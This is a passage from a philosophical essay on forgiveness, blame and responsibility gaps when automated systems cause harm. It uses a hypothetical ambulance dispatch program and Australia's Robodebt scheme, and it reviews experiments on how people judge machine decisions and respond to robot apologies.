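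People can forgive themselves too soon. A careless driver who forgave himself the next morning, before he had spoken to the child's parents, would seem not to have understood what he did. A machine could easily make the same mistake, since it could announce that it had come to terms with B's death a second after learning of it. In a future system that did have a state like remorse, the announcement would mean more if that state had first led the system to review its other decisions and help the people it had failed.

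Copies would complicate this too. If the retrained program said it forgave the version that took B's call, it might be forgiving itself or a predecessor. If the two versions are different agents, the new one has no standing to forgive the earlier one, because the earlier one did not wrong it. The new version is like an employee who forgives the person who had her job before.

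## How people respond when machines err and apologise

B's sister might sincerely forgive the dispatch program even if it cannot be to blame for anything. Philosophical argument can help decide whether her forgiveness would be fitting, but only research on people can show how often someone in her position would forgive. Psychologists and robotics researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to machines that make hard choices or mistakes. Most use invented stories or minor errors, and they usually measure approval, blame or trust rather than forgiveness.

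### Judging a machine's choice

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train. The four miners on board will die when it hits a wall. Somebody beside the track can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four versions. In the first three, they judged whoever was beside the track. In the last, they judged the engineers who had programmed the robot there.

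| Whom participants judged | Said diverting the train was permissible | Said the train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot, with a reminder that engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot and the repairman almost alike. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the 5.6 points in the last column about one time in seven. Reminding people about the engineers had a larger effect, lowering by 9.2 points the share who thought the robot could permissibly divert the train. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers have time to think, unlike someone standing at the switch.

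In version 1 of the dispatch case, the people who adopted the greatest-gain rule had time to think too. If the result carries over, B's family might accept the decision more readily if told that "the system" made it than if told that officials chose the rule. The second description is more complete, so a service could win approval by leaving out the officials' role.

The answers also bear on the dispute about moral dilemmas. Of the 715 participants who thought the train should go onto the side rail, 89 (about one in eight) also called this impermissible. Their answers resemble Walzer's view that a person, such as a politician who orders torture, can do what he ought to do and still do wrong. Some of the 89 may have misread a question, or taken "impermissible" to mean "against the rules".

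Experiments about medicine have found a clearer difference between humans and machines. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the main story, a man has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on, and participants rate their moral approval from 1 to 7.

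In the first experiment, with 628 participants, approval for turning off Andy's life support was 0.76 points lower when the doctor was a robot than when the doctor was human. Among 301 Czech speakers, the difference was 0.52 points. Participants approved of keeping Andy alive about equally whether a human or a robot decided. In a later experiment with 1,154 people, one agent recommended a decision and another made it. Approval for turning off the life support was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines. These effects are modest; in the first experiment, the combination of who decided and what they decided explained about 2% of the variation in approval.

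Another experiment gave 830 participants stories about a conscious patient who asks to die. Overall, they approved less of the robot doctor than of the human one. Only one of the four stories, in which the doctor withdraws a treatment, showed no statistically significant difference, and even there the data are compatible with a difference of up to 0.70 points. These results don't fully support the statement in the paper's abstract that the difference disappeared for active euthanasia. Laakasuo and colleagues call the whole series of experiments exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. Their last two experiments suggest that people approve less of the robot partly because they think it less competent and harder to understand.

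Competence may also help explain why the robot at the switch did as well as the repairman. In the mine-train story, the outcome on either track is certain, but a doctor has to predict whether Andy will wake. The dispatch program's estimates of survival are more like the doctor's prognosis.

The closest match to the dispatch case is a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff on the allocation of scarce resources. According to Chen and Xie, people in the study were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. B's sister might therefore tolerate the greatest-gain rule in an experienced dispatcher but object to it in a program.

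Results from before 2025 are mixed and now mainly of historical interest. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) made the first comparison of this kind between robots and humans, in two experiments with 316 participants that used the mine train dilemma. People expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save several. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports three further studies in which people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that Komatsu and colleagues found no such difference in judgments of wrongness.

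People do not always want robots to save the greatest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, by Laakasuo and colleagues, describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about a rescue after an accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving the two people who had caused the accident. They found it more acceptable for a human lifeguard to save the two than for a robot to do so.

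People can also object to a machine making the decision, whatever it decides. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this objection in nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, and traced it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Someone could object in this way and still think the dispatch program was right to choose A.

Small changes in wording can reverse results in this field. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports an experiment in which people at first rated a human as more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed phrases about the actor's state of mind and clarified the question about responsibility, participants attributed more intention to good consequences than to bad ones, for both humans and robots. A sentence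 such as "the robot decided that B could wait" may therefore produce part of the reaction an experimenter wants to measure.

### After a mistake

The machines in these dilemmas work as intended, but in versions 2 and 3 of the dispatch case, the program ranked the callers wrongly. This raises the question of whether people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found in two studies that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and that this difference was about the same for humans and machines. In a third study, the more people blamed either the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other. If this applies to version 3, a family that blames the program may blame the ambulance service too little. This gives some support to the concern, which Altehenger and Menges accepted, that blaming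 machines could distract people from those at fault.

Older studies of road accidents have conflicting results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one in which people held a self-driving vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. In another, people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly, blamed the designers as well, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

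Blame is only indirectly related to forgiveness. *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction* (2025), by two researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, addresses forgiveness directly. The article, published in *Frontiers in Computer Science*, reviews earlier work and reports new data from focus groups rather than an experiment. The researchers held four groups over Zoom with 27 people in total, mostly in their late twenties and early thirties, and asked them to recall times when technology had failed them. The participants talked about lost files, crashing applications and navigation software that sent them the wrong way.

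From these conversations, the researchers identified four ways in which people come to forgive technology:

- They weigh the cost of the error against the benefits of the device. A kindergarten teacher forgave her navigation app for traffic jams because it spared her the fear of getting lost.
- They hold a human responsible, either themselves or the people who made the device.
- They get an explanation, or a chance to complain. One woman gave up a music app after finding nowhere to send an angry message.
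- They accept that technology has faults and that they need it anyway.

Most of these responses are not forgiveness as philosophers define it. The teacher has decided that the app is worth its faults, which is a judgment about value. A user who concludes that she pressed the wrong button has excused the device. One participant said that people "have no choice but to forgive because it's part of my work", which sounds more like tolerance. Those who looked for the person behind the machine came closest to forgiving, because they had found someone who could be to blame.

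The study also cannot show whether people forgive machines as readily as they forgive each other, because nobody in the groups discussed a comparable human error. The researchers exaggerate when they call research on forgiving technology unprecedented. *When chatbots make errors* (2024) had already described an online experiment with 580 participants on whether people forgive chatbots as they forgive humans, and counsellors had been discussing forgiveness of computers since 2017.

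### Apologies, explanations and promises

Many more experiments have tested what a machine can say to win back trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) illustrates the usual strategies with a robot that has gone to the wrong room. The robot can explain that it mixed up the room numbers, apologise and promise that it won't happen again, or deny having made a mistake and blame the room information it received. It can also give a longer explanation, saying that a smudge on the cameras caused the error and that a staff member has cleaned the lens.

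*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which people work with a simulated warehouse robot that makes a minor or a serious error and then gives an ordinary or a humorous apology. The researchers expect humour to help after a minor error and to help less, or do harm, after a serious one. They plan to measure trust, its recovery and whether participants would use the robot again.

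Completed experiments generally favour apologies over denials. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a proposal for detecting and repairing robots' failures, summarises several of them. An apology in which the robot takes the blame can do more for trust than a denial, and in some conditions a denial is worse than saying nothing. A review cited in *When Robots Say No* (2025), however, found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations.

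Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers classify the messages. *When Robots Say No* also describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed something outside the robot and the least effective blamed the robot's integrity. But the delivery robot's denial also blames something outside the robot, the room information. One researcher could classify it as a denial and another as an external explanation, and the published results would lead them to opposite predictions about its effect.

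*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Users broadly preferred the explanatory ones, but they agreed less about what a chatbot should say after a hallucination, where it presents something false as fact. In each exchange, the chatbot made one mistake, the user pointed it out, and the chatbot gave one scripted apology. Because the study didn't include a chatbot that gave no apology, it can't show whether any apology restores trust better than no apology.

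*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that as failures accumulate, apologies, explanations and promises lose their power to make a robot seem capable and honest again. Trust falls further after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. According to *When Robots Say No*, Esterwood and Robert tested the main repair strategies over a series of failures and found that none fully restored trust. However, their robot kept failing, so people may not have had time to regain trust between failures.

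These results don't give a fixed number of failures after which apologies stop working. Any such number would probably depend on how serious the failures were and how well the machine worked in between. One participant in the Ben-Gurion focus groups said they could move on from an error that happened once a year, but would find it harder to be indifferent to one that happened every week.

### When a client wants to forgive a computer

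Participants in most of these experiments have little at stake, but counsellors may meet people for whom a computer's decision led to a tragedy. In *Forgiving Computers*, Prahl and Enright (2017) asked how forgiveness therapy should change for such clients. Their central claim is that forgiving a computer differs in kind from forgiving a human, so a counsellor cannot simply put the computer in the place of the offender. They discuss the problems these clients face, suggest interventions and end with a research agenda. They present the article as the start of a discussion, and it does not establish that a particular therapy works.

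The difference could matter in therapy for someone like B's sister. In one definition from psychotherapy, forgiveness is an inner process in which an injured person lets go of negative feelings and no longer wants to return the hurt. B's sister could let go of her anger at the dispatch program, but it is hard to see how she could have wanted to hurt it, or what giving up that wish would mean. A counsellor might also ask a client whose brother betrayed her to imagine what he was afraid of at the time, but there would be no point in asking B's sister to do this for the program.

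A counsellor could begin by helping her find out whom she is angry with. If it is the manager who never checked the records, she can work towards forgiving that manager in the usual way. If it is the program, understanding how it ranked B, or grieving, may help her more than looking for remorse in it. In versions 1 and 2 nobody wronged B, so treating her anger as a failure to forgive could leave her with the false belief that somebody did.

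### Using a machine again and forgiving a wrong

Trust-repair experiments usually count a repair as successful when people trust the machine more, feel less angry or agree to use it again. These measures can be far from forgiveness, as a hypothetical case shows. A hospital robot takes medicine to the wrong room, and a patient goes without it for an hour. The robot and the hospital's manager both apologise. Four nurses respond as follows.

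| Nurse | Uses the robot again | Still angry | Has forgiven somebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | no | No. She thinks nobody was at fault. |
| Tom | yes | yes | No. He blames the hospital, but the ward has no other way to get medicine. |
| Ruth | yes | no | Yes. She blamed the hospital, and gave up her resentment after the manager apologised. |
| Omar | no | no | Yes. He forgave the hospital too, but he still thinks the robot is unreliable. |

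In an experiment that measured willingness to use the robot again, the rate would be 75%. It would be the same if Tom and Ruth had both reacted like Ines, even though nobody who went back to the robot would then have forgiven anyone. Measuring anger wouldn't help much either, because it would put Ines in the same group as Ruth and Omar. *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction* defines forgiveness as a change from negative to positive feelings that lets users keep using a technology without resentment. By that definition, Ines has forgiven the robot and Omar has not. The definition may cover what a manufacturer wants to know, but it leaves out whether anybody did wrong.

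Researchers could measure forgiveness more directly by asking people what they believe about the error. Before the apology, they could ask each nurse whether anyone did wrong and, if so, who. Afterwards, they could ask whether she still blames that person and, if not, why her view changed. They could ask separately how often she expects the robot to fail. A nurse who says "I see now that it was nobody's fault" has excused the error, while one who says "they should have tested it, but I don't hold it against them any more" has probably forgiven it.

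### Trust that a machine has not earned

An apology can make people trust a machine more without making the machine more reliable. Suppose a hospital robot that delivers medicine goes to the wrong room on 10% of its trips, so that 1,000 trips include 100 errors. After one bad delivery, the nurses check half of its trips, chosen at random, and catch 50 of the errors. The robot then apologises, which persuades them to check only a tenth of its trips, so they catch 10 errors and miss 90. In an experiment on trust, the apology would count as a success, although 40 more patients would have to wait for their medicine.

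Recovered trust is sometimes justified. When a hospital robot apologises for an error and says that somebody has cleaned its lens, nurses have good reason to check it less if the claim is true, but the apology misleads them if it is false. An experiment could separate these cases by giving every participant the same apology, repairing the robot for only half of them, and measuring how long the other half took to notice that theirs had not been repaired.

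Some results suggest that the danger is real. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which a robot that had previously failed offered to lead people out of a building. Fewer people followed it when it had tried to repair trust after the failure rather than during it, though the timing of a message has no obvious connection with how well a robot can guide people out. Bai and Chen's finding is also worrying, because blaming an outside cause would be honest in version 2, where the caller misreported B's symptoms, but dishonest in version 3. A service that chose its words only to restore trust would have a reason to blame the caller in both.

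Other results suggest that people are harder to persuade. In a 2021 study by Hald and colleagues, cited by the Ben-Gurion researchers, explaining or acknowledging an error did not increase users' trust in the technology, although participants in the Ben-Gurion study said that explanations helped them to forgive. People also take later performance into account, as the sharper loss of trust after a broken promise shows.

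That correction works only for people who see the later performance. A nurse who works with the same robot every day will soon notice if its promises are worthless. But most people rarely call an ambulance, and a caller who waits too long cannot tell whether the program underrated her need or somebody else needed the ambulance more. If the service in version 3 apologised to B's family and promised to do better, but didn't correct its records, second-language callers would have almost no way to discover this from their own experience.

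## What falls to the people who build and use the system

If the dispatch program can neither feel remorse nor owe anybody an explanation, either people bear the moral residue of its choices or nobody does. In version 3, these people are easy to identify, because the makers could have checked the training records and the ambulance service could have asked them to. Philosophers worry more about harms for which nobody seems to be responsible.

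### When nobody seems to be responsible

A *responsibility gap* arises when a machine causes harm and nobody can properly hold the machine or any human responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people trace the fault to its designer, owner or operator, who control what it does. But a machine that learns from experience may do things none of them could have foreseen. Matthias thought society would have to accept such gaps or do without these machines.

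None of the three versions of the dispatch case contains a clear responsibility gap. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) use Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which there is a gap only if a normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If "responsible" means "to blame", a human dispatcher would not have been responsible in version 1 or 2 either, and the makers are responsible in version 3.

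A responsibility gap would be more plausible if the program had learned to underrate callers who pause before answering, and no test known at the time could have revealed it. We would blame a human dispatcher who lost patience with hesitant callers, but the program's makers would have done everything anyone could ask of them. According to Danaher, Daniel Tigard denies that even this is a gap, because he thinks it is a mistake to demand that somebody be blamed when nobody is an appropriate target.

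People can also have other responsibilities for a harm when nobody is to blame for it. Danaher cites a report for the European Commission on driverless vehicles that distinguishes five possible gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to give a public account of the harm, nobody to blame, nobody to pay damages, nobody with a duty to prevent the harm, or nobody who tries to become the sort of person who takes responsibility. In the case of the hesitant callers, nobody is to blame, but the ambulance service could still explain what happened, pay the families and change the program.

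### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Most writers on the subject want to close these gaps or show that they don't exist. Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome them. His argument has three claims:

1. Moral choices are often tragic, because values or obligations conflict in a way that no decision can resolve, and any choice leaves a stain or remainder.
2. People cope with tragic choices by denying the conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by taking responsibility for it, and each of these has costs.
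3. Machines make it less costly to hand a choice over, which is a reason to welcome some of the gaps that result.

He relies mainly on Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman for the first claim. He adds that the problem would exist even if they were wrong about morality, because somebody who is unsure how to rank freedom against wellbeing will keep wondering whether she chose correctly, whichever she picks.

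Danaher calls denial *illusionism*. A man may say he cares about the climate and keep taking long flights without noticing any conflict. This protects him from distress and indecision, but only as long as he avoids the truth. *Delegation* often works better. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can let an arbitrator decide. The burden may then fall heavily on somebody else, as it does on the content moderators who look at traumatic material so that Facebook's users don't have to. *Responsibilisation* means making the choice oneself and living with it. This builds character, but it can lead to excessive guilt, and other people may punish someone for a choice that had no good option.

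Danaher assumes that present-day machines feel no distress when they choose. A dispatcher who would otherwise have decided between callers 1,000 times a year could leave the decisions to a program and avoid the distress without passing it to anyone else. But this works only if people don't then hold whoever put the program in charge responsible for its choices. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

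It isn't clear how many choices count as tragic. Version 1 seems not to be tragic by Danaher's definition, because A's claim was stronger and settled what to do. But he also says that a person who gives to the more effective of two charities leaves a remainder, and that people are irreplaceable. These claims suggest that version 1 is tragic. On this wider reading, nearly every decision about scarce public money would be tragic, and officials could disown responsibility for much of their work.

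One of the four criticisms Danaher answers is that people could avoid the burden of choosing by drawing lots, as sailors on a sinking raft might, without sophisticated machines. He replies that computers are good at running large lotteries, and that many choices, such as how to divide money among hospitals, call for weighing rather than chance. He is right, but where weighing helps, some answers are better than others, and somebody can be at fault for a bad one.

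Ezio Di Nucci also objects, because he thinks nobody can delegate responsibility to a machine. If hospital managers let a program divide their budget, they remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing a delegate is a separate act, which can be blameless even if the delegate decides badly. This reply is convincing for a single decision that nobody could have predicted, but less so for a predictable pattern. Officials who adopt the greatest-gain rule, for example, know that about 1,000 callers a year will lose under it.

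Danaher also replies that nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice. If so, human dispatchers never deserved blame for such outcomes, and the gap existed before the program did. Danaher seems happy to accept this, since he hopes that machines will help break the habit of blaming people for tragic choices. But his argument then depends mostly on the claim about tragic choices and little on machines.

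The third criticism is about *agency laundering*, hiding one's part in a harm by passing the decision through something else. Rubel and colleagues describe the practice using the example of Facebook, whose automated system had helped to place antisemitic advertisements. The company promised to change but denied responsibility for what had happened, citing the system's complexity. Danaher answers that if a choice really was tragic, there is no responsibility to launder. He wants organisations to show openly that a choice is tragic before they delegate it, and suggests that insurance funds could pay for unexpected harm.

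This answer gives the organisation that delegates a difficult task. On the night B died, a justified loss and faulty weighing looked exactly alike. A service that had already classed its dispatch decisions as tragic would have an explanation ready for every death, and less reason to look for the fault in version 3.

Finally, critics say that machines can make tragic choices harder to ignore. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict reoffending, wrongly gave high scores to black defendants more often than to white ones. Researchers then showed that no such program can meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once, so its designers have to decide which to sacrifice. Danaher accepts this but replies that designers could deliberately make a system opaque, so that nobody has to see the trade-off. This is his weakest answer, because in version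 1 the service owes B's family an explanation, and an opaque system would leave it with none to give. Opacity would also help hide the poor records in version 3.

### Sparing people from wrongdoing

Mainz and colleagues welcome some responsibility gaps for a different reason. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. In their main example, a government has to choose whether officials or an AI system will decide who qualifies for financial aid. Suppose both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. Either way, some applicants don't get money they should have had. If officials decide, some of those officials have wronged the applicants. If the system decides and nobody is responsible for its mistakes, no official has done wrong.

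Mainz and colleagues think wrongdoing makes the wrongdoer's life go worse even when it leads to no punishment, blame or guilty conscience. Suppose your daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with a woman called Dora. One of them attacked the other, who was only defending herself, and nobody will ever find out who attacked whom. Mainz and colleagues think you should still hope, for Anna's sake, that she was not the attacker.

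If Mainz and colleagues are right, their argument applies to people Danaher's does not. For example, a racist recruiter who enjoys rejecting black applicants faces no dilemma and feels no distress. Mainz and colleagues think that replacing him with a machine would be good for him as well as the applicants, because he would do less wrong.

One objection is that automation also deprives people of the chance to do right. Mainz and colleagues reply that wrong decisions may matter more than right ones, and that even if they matter equally, the overall effect depends heavily on how often people are right. They imagine officials who are right only four times in ten. If a right decision adds 10 points of value to the life of the person who makes it and a wrong one subtracts 10, the officials average 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 points per decision. An automated decision scores 0 because nobody is responsible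 for it.

The same calculation favours humans when they make better decisions. If human dispatchers ranked the callers correctly in 960 of the year's 1,000 conflicts, they would score 9,600 − 400 = 9,200 points. The machine would score higher only if a wrong decision counted more than 24 times as much as a right one. Perhaps it does when somebody dies, but that needs an argument. Some of the 40 mistakes would also be blameless, like the one in version 2, so they would not make the dispatchers wrongdoers.

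Mainz and colleagues claim only that there is a pro tanto reason to create responsibility gaps, one that other reasons may outweigh. The most obvious of these concern the applicants, since a woman who wrongly loses her benefits is unlikely to be comforted by learning that no official did anything wrong.

### Owing someone a person who decides

Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a moral agent should own life-changing decisions. She bases this on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls *recognition respect*, the respect people deserve simply as persons. A judge who sends a man to prison for life should have to face him and stand behind the sentence. A judge who reads out a program's result does not do this, even if the sentence is correct. The defendant also deserves a judgment about his own case, but the program's prediction is about people who resemble him in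 certain respects.

Danaher treats the burden of choosing as bad for the person who chooses. Susienka thinks nobody should be unmoved by a decision like this, so some of that burden is owed to the person the decision affects. They disagree less if we separate attention from suffering. A doctor who thinks hard about a patient, explains her decision and answers for it has given the patient most of what Susienka asks for, even if she feels no distress afterwards. Her distress could therefore be relieved without taking the decision away from her.

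Susienka focuses on decisions that are not urgent, made by people who already have duties to those affected, such as doctors and judges. She treats driverless cars separately, partly because a human often has no time to take control. The dispatch case has features of both, since the service has a duty of care to its callers but must choose quickly. Susienka also allows that a machine may sometimes be the best option, for instance if the alternative is a long delay or a biased official. So her argument does not clearly require a human to choose between A and B. It applies more strongly to the officials who adopted the greatest-gain rule and to whoever explains B's death to the family, because their tasks are not urgent.

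Robert Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to attribute remorse to a machine, and he leaves responsibility with the people who design or use it. The decision about Adam's father was still Adam's, even though he followed the app. According to Danaher, Sparrow took a stricter view of autonomous weapons in a 2007 paper, arguing that armies should not use systems that cannot be responsible for what they do, because using them would undermine the principles of just war.

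### Where the residue goes

Whether delegation removes residue or only moves it depends on the kind of residue. It removes much of the feeling. In version 1, nobody at the dispatch centre had to turn B down. The officials who adopted the rule may regret what happened, but they were thinking about callers in general and may never hear B's name.

The service would owe B's family an explanation if a human dispatcher had chosen A, and it still owes one if software it bought makes the choice. Danaher partly concedes this by proposing an insurance fund that would pay people for harm that no individual is liable for. There was little reason to think that a human dispatcher in version 1 would bear a moral stain, so there is little stain to pass on to the officials.

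Delegation can also create new grounds for remorse. When one rule replaces 1,000 separate choices, any fault in it affects every caller it applies to. The poor records in version 3 affected all second-language callers, whereas a prejudiced dispatcher would have wronged only the callers who reached her. The people who choose and test a program also have time to think, so they have reason to be more careful than a dispatcher could be, and more to regret if they were not.

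### The person nearest the machine

An ambulance service could try to prevent a responsibility gap by having a dispatcher confirm each of the program's choices. But people may then blame her for decisions she did not really control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Danaher explains that in Elish's work on automated driving, the person in the car takes the blame instead of the system's owners, although she usually had no say in how the system was designed or run.

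Supervisors may also be reluctant to intervene. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe, that their main role may be "soaking up fault". In the Swedish dispatch trial, staff kept the final say but usually sent the first ambulance to the patient marked on the screen.

Suppose a dispatcher in version 3 sees that the program ranks A five points above B. She has a few seconds to decide, and the screen doesn't show that the program's estimates for second-language callers are too low. If she confirms the choice, the service can later say that a human made the final decision, which would be true but misleading. To make her responsible for more than pressing a button, the service would have to tell her how the program tends to fail, give her time to question it, and not punish her for overruling it.

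Something similar happened to teachers in Bangladesh in 2020, when an algorithm lowered many of their students' grades in British school qualifications. The students blamed the teachers, who had no control over the algorithm. The exam boards eventually withdrew the grades and many students apologised, but the teachers still resented the boards for using them "as human shields". *After Harm* (Wong and Rieder, 2025) takes the case from a study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues.

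### Repair after an algorithm has failed

The students in Bangladesh got better grades in the end, but many still felt a deep sense of injustice. Wong and Rieder conclude that it is not enough to shut a harmful system down, reverse its decisions and pay compensation. They draw on the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, whose 2006 book *Moral Repair* starts from the idea that nobody can undo a wrong. What people can do is bring a damaged relationship into an acceptable state, which may differ from the state it was in before. Wong and Rieder adapt her account into six tasks:

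1. Find the people responsible, who may include those who developed, ran or authorised the system, and hold them to account.
2. Acknowledge the harm and address it, with apologies and assurances that it will not happen again as well as practical remedies.
3. Reaffirm the moral standards that the harm called into doubt.
4. Restore confidence that people who design and use such systems will respect those standards.
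5. Rebuild reasonable hope that the people in charge deserve trust.
6. Reconnect those who did wrong with those they harmed, as far as possible.

Wong and Rieder think these tasks fall to the community if nobody seems to be responsible. This would suit the case of the hesitant callers, where a city council could listen to the families and pay them even though nobody was at fault. But while a council can say it is sorry about a harm it did not cause, it cannot apologise on behalf of a company that should have tested its software. If the council steps in too early, it may also help the company avoid apologising.

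Most of the six tasks presuppose a wrong, so they apply fully only to version 3. The other versions leave lighter duties.

| | What B's family and others should receive | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (justified loss) | an explanation of the rule and the estimates; a chance to challenge the rule; a review of whether there are enough ambulances | the ambulance service; the city for the review |
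| Version 2 (blameless mistake) | an explanation that includes the mistake; a check on whether better questions could catch false reports; perhaps money from a common fund | the service; whoever runs the fund |
| Version 3 (faulty weighing) | an admission of fault and an apology; compensation; corrected records, with proof; a search for other callers whom the program underrated | the makers and the service, each for its own part |

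In version 1, the first task is still useful, because somebody should tell the family "we chose this rule, and this is why". In version 2, the family should learn that the ambulance could have helped B more than A. Money from a common fund would share the cost of bad luck that fell on one family, and would not be an admission of guilt.

The makers in version 3 should apologise for training the program on poor records, and the service should apologise for not testing it before relying on it. Neither apology replaces the other. To restore confidence, the service could publish the program's error rates by language. Reconnection is the task most likely to fail, because B's sister may never want to meet anyone from the service, and she is entitled to refuse. The service still has to carry out the other tasks, whether or not she forgives it.

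### Robodebt

Australia has been trying to repair a harm of this kind for several years. Between 2015 and 2019, its government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt, and wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money. The scheme compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year, so the system divided the recorded income evenly across the fortnights.

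Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The system would divide her annual income of $26,000 by 26 and treat her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly reported earning nothing. It would then calculate that the government had overpaid her. The method worked only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. To challenge a debt, people often had to find payslips that were several years old.

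This was faulty weighing, as in version 3. The government had a legitimate interest in recovering overpayments, but it gave too little weight to the people it might wrongly accuse. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reports that a royal commission, a high-level public inquiry, found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The inquiry also linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

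There was no responsibility gap, because people had chosen the averaging method and anyone who tried it on a seasonal worker could have seen the fault. The scheme is also an awkward real counterpart to the example of the government that automates decisions about financial aid. Automation let officials wrong far more people than they could have by hand, whereas Mainz and colleagues hoped it might spare officials from wrongdoing.

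The government settled a class action in 2020, agreeing to refund or cancel the debts and pay compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the compensation at about $112 million, distributed in 2022. InDaily reports that about half of the victims would have received less than $100 each, because the payment covered only interest on the money they had lost. The royal commission's 2023 report brought new evidence of misfeasance (the wrongful use of legal authority), and the victims' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024. A year later, the government agreed to pay more. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

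| Item | Australian dollars |
|---|---|
| Unlawful debts refunded or cancelled | about 1.76 billion |
| Compensation distributed in 2022 | about 112 million |
| Further compensation approved in 2026 | 475 million |
| Administration of the new settlement | up to 60 million |
| Legal costs of the new settlement | up to 13.5 million |

These come to about $2.42 billion, but most of that is money the government had no right to demand. The new compensation averages $3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who registered (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The payments were due before the end of 2026, and the government planned a law to exempt them from tax (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026)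 reported in August that the company that had financed the case was still in dispute over the payout.

The apologies are harder to assess than the payments. In June 2020 Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in Parliament for any hurt or harm in how the government had dealt with the matter. Apologising for "any" harm leaves unstated what the government did wrong. When a later government agreed to the new settlement, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland was much clearer, calling the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. But she blamed it on the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government. Identifying those she held responsible is part of repair, but it also distances her own government from the wrong, even though the debts were demanded in the name of the Commonwealth of Australia, which both governments served.

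The people harmed responded differently, and some had mixed feelings. Felicity Button, one of the lead applicants, told Neos Kosmos that she felt she and the other victims had "been heard and finally have our voice back". TRT World reports that she also spoke of a "bitter sweetness", because some people had suffered damage that nobody could repair. SBS described her as one of many victims still seeking accountability. When the judge approved the settlement, he thanked victims who had taken part in the case, particularly Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, who had each lost a son to suicide.

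The number of people who registered is weak evidence of whether they accepted the outcome. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* puts the size of the class action at about 450,000 people, so fewer than a third of them registered for the new payment. Some of the rest may have been ineligible, missed the notice, or wanted nothing more to do with the government. Registering also doesn't mean forgiving, since a person can take the $3,800 and still want the officials who approved the scheme to answer for it.
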